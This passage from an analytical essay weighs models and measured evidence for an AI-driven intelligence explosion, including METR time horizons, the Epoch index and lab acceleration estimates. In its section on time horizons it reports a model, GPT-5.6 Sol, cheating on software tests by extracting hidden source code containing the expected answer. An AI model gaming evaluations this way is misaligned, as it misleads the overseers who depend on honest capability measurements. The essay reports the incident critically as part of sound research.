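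Both points seem right, but for different numbers of copies. A few more Avas would probably be as good as a few more hires, but a field made up only of Avas might miss a lot. The model is sensitive to this loss. If the effective number of researchers rises as (CA)^γ, the growth exponent is 1 + γλ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, growth is hyperbolic only if γ is above about 0.83.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

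When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this method to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year. They measure effort as an average of researchers and computing power, weighted by spending, and assume that it also triples each year. This makes r equal to 1, which is on the border of hyperbolic growth.

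Other published estimates of algorithmic progress give other answers. If effort triples each year in every case, the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect imply the following values of r, and so does a sixfold figure from Genewein and colleagues:

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small systems | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest systems | 0.8 |
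| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of AI development | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | Modern AI models, from many benchmarks | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | All of AI development | 2.1 |

How fast effort grows is also uncertain. Staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, but not all staff are researchers, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their spending. If effort only doubled each year, every value in the last column would be about 1.6 times as large.

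Another approach is to study older kinds of software with longer records, as Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, a simple calculation gives an r of about 1.5, while a fuller statistical model gives a median of about 1.1. One of their 90% intervals runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both slowing and explosive growth.

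Cunningham and colleagues also cite this work, along with an analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), as evidence that progress in software would not accelerate "without additional feedback loops". This means that β is above 0, so a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower percentage progress. It is compatible with a returns ratio, r, above 1, because r describes what happens when the number of AI researchers rises with efficiency.

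Estimates of r therefore neither establish nor rule out hyperbolic growth. They also come from a period when people did most of the research and computing power was growing rapidly. Using them to predict what AI systems doing research would achieve on fixed hardware assumes that λ and β would stay the same.

### Whether harder ideas prevent an explosion

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI systems that do research could help with one cause of the decline, the growing amount that a scientist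 has to know, but Thorstad argues that progress would still get harder because the remaining problems are themselves more difficult.

The research-returns model includes the fishing-out effect as β, and growth is still hyperbolic if β is smaller than λ. In most fields, success doesn't add researchers, since a new drug, for example, can't do drug research. Falling research productivity in medicine therefore shows that β is above 0, but not what would happen if each discovery also enlarged the research workforce.

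Chips provide a better comparison. From 1971 to 2014, capacity doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, which gives an r of about 5. Chips are a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find, yet with this r they would easily pass the test for hyperbolic growth if they could do all the work of designing and making better chips.

This reply shows that the number of AI researchers could grow hyperbolically despite diminishing returns, but not that any of them would become more intelligent.

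In the power-law model, ideas become harder to find at a steady pace but never run out, so diminishing returns alone can't stop A from rising. Ord cautions that this is a by-product of the formula. The supply of ideas could instead be finite, like fish in a pond, and past data on discoveries may not show how many are left.

### While AI does only part of the research

An r above 1 is enough for hyperbolic growth only if AI does all the research and the labour it supplies rises in proportion to its efficiency. Until then, the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues break it into three links:

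r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If the product of these elasticities is above 1, improvements in AI accelerate further progress without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. The acceleration may stop if the elasticities later fall.

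The estimate of the last link uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's scale is arbitrary, but converting it into capability differently would change the last two links in opposite directions and leave their product the same. On past data, each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points. The estimate assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. When r is 1, the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

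Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. This assumes that a 16-point rise in the index made research four times as productive, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers judged AI's effect on their own work. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though they expect the effect per point to keep rising.

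This conclusion depends heavily on r. If 9% is right, the acceleration is already self-sustaining for any r above about 1.8, and the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress implies an r of 2.1. If AI only doubled productivity over the same 16 points, the threshold would be about 3.6. The negative result is therefore tentative, as a positive one would be.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks the feedback

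AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a laboratory can't run a thousand times as many experiments just because it has a thousand times as many researchers. One estimate is that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work, and 10% for the final training of systems it released. If experiments and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, the number of experiments could limit progress.

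A simple model combines labour and experimental computing with the same kind of power mean that can combine uneven abilities. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research spending (a share that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the cost of developing AI models) and computing for the rest. Computing then stays fixed while AI labour rises:

| How well labour can replace computing | Effective research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
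|---|---|---|
| Well (power of ½) | 126 times | 112,000 times |
| Moderately (geometric mean) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Poorly (harmonic mean) | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

How well AI labour can replace computing can determine whether growth explodes or slows down. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the growth exponent was 1.1 when AI labour was the only input. If labour is only a third of the input, the exponent starts at 0.7, whether substitution is poor, moderate or good. With moderate substitution, it stays at 0.7. With poor substitution, it falls towards 0.5, so growth slows further. With good substitution, labour gradually becomes the dominant input, and the exponent passes 1 after AI labour has risen a hundredfold.

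Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI laboratories can substitute between labour and computing by looking at how the laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of the two. The findings were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

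The growth exponent also depends on the scale at which researchers have to test ideas. If they can use small systems, better algorithms let each experiment use less computing, so the same chips can run more experiments. Labour and experiments would then rise together with A, and the exponent would return to 1.1 even if labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. If researchers can trust an idea only after it works on the largest systems, they don't get this increase in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments need more computing as training runs get larger.

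The computation available for a system's final training run may be a separate bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. Better algorithms would then stop increasing capability until more chips were available for training.

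Cunningham and colleagues point out another possible explanation, which is that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that use a fixed amount better. We can't tell from past data how many such algorithms exist.

### Bottlenecks and combined feedback loops

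Thorstad makes the bottleneck objection more generally. The slowest parts of an algorithm limit how fast it can run, just as waiting for experiments limits how much a project gains from faster thinking. Researchers have already worked on search methods and neural networks for decades, so these may have limited room for improvement. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build.

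Cunningham and colleagues think uneven progress is likely to produce "growth spurts". If training a system requires two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, then even reducing the cost of that process to zero would only double overall efficiency. Gains are also limited when something already works fairly well. For example, if the software that controls a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, it can improve by at most a factor of two. In either case, an observer might see several months of accelerating progress and mistake a temporary spurt for the beginning of hyperbolic growth.

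AI could also work on the bottlenecks, whose relative importance makes them more attractive targets, but it may be much worse at some of them. It is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing system run faster, and less where testing takes a lot of resources, such as redesigning the system's basic structure.

Several sources of feedback can also be stronger together than any one of them alone. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) use a network of linked kinds of innovation to study this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* For example, better AI can raise economic output, and people can invest some of that output in more chips, which make AI better still.

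A small invented example shows why the links matter. Let S be the efficiency of software and H the amount of hardware:

dS/dt = S^0.8 H^0.3

dH/dt = H^0.8 S^0.3

If hardware stays fixed, software growth slows down because its exponent is only 0.8. The same is true of hardware if software stays fixed. But if both start at the same level and grow together, each follows the power law with an exponent of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and growth is hyperbolic. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the test for larger networks is whether the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. In this example it is 1.1.

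So evidence that software alone can't produce an explosion is not enough to rule one out. However, the wider loops are slower because they require raising money and building factories and data centres. The economy might also fail to grow fast enough to pay for the next round of investment. Political opposition could slow them too. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

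### Physical constraints

Thorstad uses chips to show how sustained growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and exposes them to quantum effects. Packing more together requires more energy and produces more heat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar limits eventually.

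The main reply is that an explosion in software doesn't require better chips. The research-returns model holds C fixed, so its conclusion would still hold if Moore's law ended. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. This makes a thousandfold gain in efficiency more plausible, although gains in reproducing an old system don't necessarily carry over to improving the best new ones.

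Software has its own limits, and the explosion might end well before it reaches the limits of physics. Ord notes that even an optimal neural network may be far less intelligent than the best system possible with the same computing power. The available data may lack information that a system needs to learn certain skills, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Self-improvement could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

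Genewein and colleagues agree that frictions in finite systems usually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve long before the singularity, but they add that nobody knows at what point this would happen for automated AI research. Physical constraints are therefore a very good reason to reject infinite intelligence, but a much weaker reason to reject any particular finite multiple of human intelligence.

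### Who has the burden of proof

Thorstad argues that the claim that hyperbolic growth would continue through many orders of magnitude is extraordinary, so it should start with a low probability and its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence. He thinks it is not enough to show that such growth is possible or to give a few suggestive considerations. He doesn't claim that his objections make an intelligence explosion impossible.

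Part of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's reply is to defend a weaker claim. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it, and faces less convincing objections. This is a good reason to take the consequences of faster AI progress seriously, but it doesn't provide the evidence Thorstad demands for the strong version, which is the one he attacks.

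They also use the research-returns model to defend strong growth assumptions. This shifts some of the burden of proof, because an r slightly above 1 isn't extraordinary. Estimates fall on both sides of 1, and no principle seems to favour the lower ones. If AI could do all the research, short-lived hyperbolic growth would follow from fairly ordinary assumptions.

The claim that r would stay above 1 while efficiency rose by many orders of magnitude remains extraordinary. A local estimate of r can't show this, just as one observation about Turing can't support the proportionality thesis everywhere. Forecasters have tended to be cautious about much milder accelerations. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. Neither probability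 is negligible, but a single tripling falls far short of sustained hyperbolic growth.

### From more AI labour to more intelligence

The arguments discussed so far support different conclusions. The proportionality thesis and Bostrom's model are about intelligence, but their evidence is weak. The research-returns model has better evidence, but its A is efficiency, so the replies based on it (those about harder ideas, experiments on small systems, and software gains on fixed chips) concern the amount of AI labour.

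Someone could extend the replies to intelligence by arguing that an enormous number of AI researchers would discover how to make more intelligent systems. This is plausible, but it also requires an estimate of how much research improves capability. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities need to improve for the feedback to continue. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while progress elsewhere may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. The acceleration could still spread to broad capabilities if, for example, a narrow system discovered how to learn new skills from very little experience.

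Their figure for the Epoch index suggests roughly how much a labour explosion might add to capability. If better algorithms have the same effect as more training computation, a thousandfold rise in efficiency would add about 45 points, slightly less than three times the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be a very large improvement if it happened in a year. But each further thousandfold rise would add only another 45 points, and the index doesn't measure how many times more intelligent the resulting system would be.

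## What measured AI progress shows

If AI capability were growing hyperbolically, its doubling time would keep getting shorter. The records for METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are long enough to check this roughly. AI companies have also begun publishing figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. These figures are more direct evidence of the feedback from AI to AI research, but outsiders can verify very little of them.

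### The trend in time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated the trend again with more tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the data start:

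| Data from | Doubling time, old set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, new set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times get shorter down each column, as they would under hyperbolic growth. But each period includes the ones below it, so the three measurements in a column aren't independent. A single speed-up around 2024 would produce the same pattern, because a later starting date leaves fewer slow years in the average.

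Part of the speed-up also comes from the choice of tasks. For data from 2023 onwards, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, mainly because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 (by 35% and 57%) and raised those for GPT-5 (by 55%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (by 11%). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, identifies another possible distortion. How long a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, but the relationship has a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes. The best systems' horizons rose through that range, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Steadily improving systems would seem to speed up there if difficulty rises unusually slowly across the range,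 or to slow down if it rises unusually fast.

The newest estimates are the least certain. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 14.5 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary, METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. The doubling time since 2023 is now 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

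Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 hours to 66. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon doubled about once a year between the two releases if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, and about every six weeks if it is 66. Lee concludes that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

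The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best systems fail. Its set includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

Cheating adds more uncertainty. In June 2026 METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* puts the model's time horizon between 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts. At one doubling every four months, that range covers a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable.

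In November METR published an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In its title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some capabilities and weaker performance where a task requires judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, but they rated newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. These ratings are ordinal, so they show improvement but not a growth rate.

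### A straight line on the Epoch index

Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. So the index shows one clear increase in pace, followed by roughly two years with no sign of another.

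A straight line on this index still means very fast progress. Each tenfold increase in training compute has added about 15 points, so a gain of 14 or 15 points a year corresponds to roughly a tenfold annual increase in effective compute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months, which agrees with METR's recent figures. All three quantities therefore fit an exponential since 2024.

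The straight line doesn't show that everything else we care about is growing exponentially. Suppose a system's research output were proportional to 1 divided by its distance from 200 points on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so if the index kept rising at a constant 14 points a year, output would reach infinity in a little over two years. Nobody has a reason to believe this particular formula, but the index data don't rule it out.

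The line also doesn't show what better algorithms would achieve on fixed hardware, because computing power was growing the whole time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that software contributed 52% of the growth in capability and computing power the rest.

### Forecasts with ever shorter doublings

Some forecasters assume hyperbolic growth. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. One argument for such a curve is that as tasks get longer, doubling their length adds fewer new skill requirements. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour one may require new skills, but a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one.

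Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10% less time. The total in months is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in 40 months. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent p of about 1.15.

| Months from now | Growth with constant 4-month doublings | Growth if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times |
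| 24 | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | Infinite |

After a year the two forecasts differ by 30%, which is far less than the uncertainty in any recent horizon. But the date of the infinity depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is assumed to be than the last. If each is only 5% shorter, the date moves from 40 months to 80.

The current horizon has no effect on that date. Even if AI systems could only do one-second tasks, their horizon would still reach infinity in 40 months, provided it was now doubling every 4 months. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the curve, because the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption about doubling times.

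In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong, β-redex noted that the *AI 2027* curve required 4 hours by the end of the year. β-redex called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would reach 4 hours in time. Naam's version of METR's chart has Claude Mythos Preview reaching 4 hours in early 2026, so the curve was wrong by months rather than years, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

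Naam himself criticizes the curve for describing benchmark tasks rather than real work. He calculates that AI systems now succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for faulty tools and badly specified tasks. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates these lengths by a factor of more than 100.

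Naam acknowledges that the forecasters had said they expected some gap. METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the particular area might be up to ten times as fast. The forecasters have since updated their model, although Naam says it still projects a singularity fairly soon.

A constant gap wouldn't change the growth law, since even a 100-fold gap is less than seven doublings, or a little over two years at the current pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts required.

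### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own. By OpenAI's own estimates, the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Whether this is fast progress depends on the success rate someone chooses. If success falls with task length along the S-shaped curve that METR uses, and the middle of each band stands for the whole band, the figures imply roughly these horizons:

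| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the length of real research tasks that agents can complete has grown almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, but at 80% it has barely grown, as Naam found. Agents improved a lot at long tasks but apparently still failed many short ones. The 80% figures are uncertain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the calculation. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

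The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI still describes people as a core part of the research loop.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct test of whether AI can advance AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR very roughly estimated that people spend $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR also calculated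 how much could be spent on each model before human work became the better buy, and the amounts ranged from nothing to $3,300. So the best of these models could compete with people on small improvements but not on expensive ones.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. In September 2026 it reported a rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by its own models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which research at Anthropic is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. A rising share of the work doesn't necessarily mean much faster progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

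Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August 2026 the company didn't believe it had reached this point. In September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. In its November report, it estimated that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed, with a lot of uncertainty,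 about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is real, but few outsiders can check it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

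Even if the figure of 1.9 is right, AI may not be the main cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't responsible. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since training computation is only one input. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

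Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would help explain why the company's index sped up while the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at 14 or 15 points a year. Another reason is that METR's data include three recent models that Anthropic hasn't released. The estimate was about 1.7 without the newest of them.

Staff at Anthropic give much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The 12-fold figure may still be compatible with the lower one. If people became 12 times as fast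 at half of their work and no faster at the other half, they would be 1.8 times as fast overall.

METR's result is compatible with the tentative finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself without more chips and people. If AI only doubled research productivity over the period they studied, the threshold for the returns ratio r is about 3.6, well above the 2.1 that the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies. However, doubling the pace of progress may take more than a doubling of productivity, because extra research effort partly duplicates itself. With a λ of 0.6, productivity must rise by a factor of 3.2, and the threshold for r falls to about 2.1. A twofold acceleration may therefore also be compatible with feedback right at the threshold.

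### Growth laws that fit the record

One way to test the growth laws is to fit each one to METR's January estimates for GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes), two models released 29 months apart. The fitted laws can then be used to predict the result for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

| Growth law | Predicted horizon in February 2026 |
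|---|---|
| Linear | 4.3 hours |
| Exponential | 8.4 hours |
| Hyperbolic, each doubling 10% shorter | 13 hours |
| Hyperbolic, each doubling half as long | Infinite since August 2025 |

Linear growth is too slow, and it fits the full record since 2019 much worse. The hyperbola with p = 2, the growth law in Solomonoff's model, is far too fast. The exponential and the mild hyperbola both fall well within the interval. A double exponential with suitable constants, which has no asymptote, would also fall within it, as would a logistic curve still far from its ceiling. The mild hyperbola comes closest to 12 hours, but this means little because the estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

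The Epoch index is harder to reconcile with the mild hyperbola. If effective compute followed a growth exponent of 1.15, the index would climb about 40% faster after every 15-point gain. It has gained nearly 30 points since September 2024, so its pace should have roughly doubled. Epoch AI's estimates of 15 and then 14 points a year show no such speedup, although averages over long periods could hide a smaller one.

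Both tests cover a period in which people directed nearly all the research, so they can't rule out a different growth law later. In Kendiukhov's model, for example, the exponent jumps to 2 once AI does the engineering.

The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts is speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined rate climbs towards 10-fold a year even if neither company speeds up, whereas the rate of hyperbolic growth rises without limit.

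### Measurements that would tell them apart

Longer tasks with measured human times would narrow the intervals for the newest systems. Running old and new systems on the same tasks, with the same rules about cheating, would also help researchers avoid mistaking a change in the test for a change in the trend.

A more specific test is possible at Anthropic. If effective compute grows hyperbolically, equal gains on the index multiply the pace of its rise by equal factors. So if the pace has doubled over some number of points, it should double again over the same number of further points, in half the time. If the pace instead settles at twice its old level, growth is still exponential, only faster. Comparing periods with similar growth in computing power would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of more chips.

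*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies and independent organisations track how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than people. Unlike benchmark scores, these figures would show how far AI has replaced human labour.

None of these measurements includes the generation time, which Ord shows must shrink rapidly towards zero for growth to be singular. According to the Indian Express' account of METR's report, Anthropic finished training three internal models in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026, about one to two months apart. These gaps are only a rough clue to the generation time, because training runs can overlap and one model need not have helped to build the next. A proper record would show when each model began to contribute to research and when a successor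 built with its help took over.
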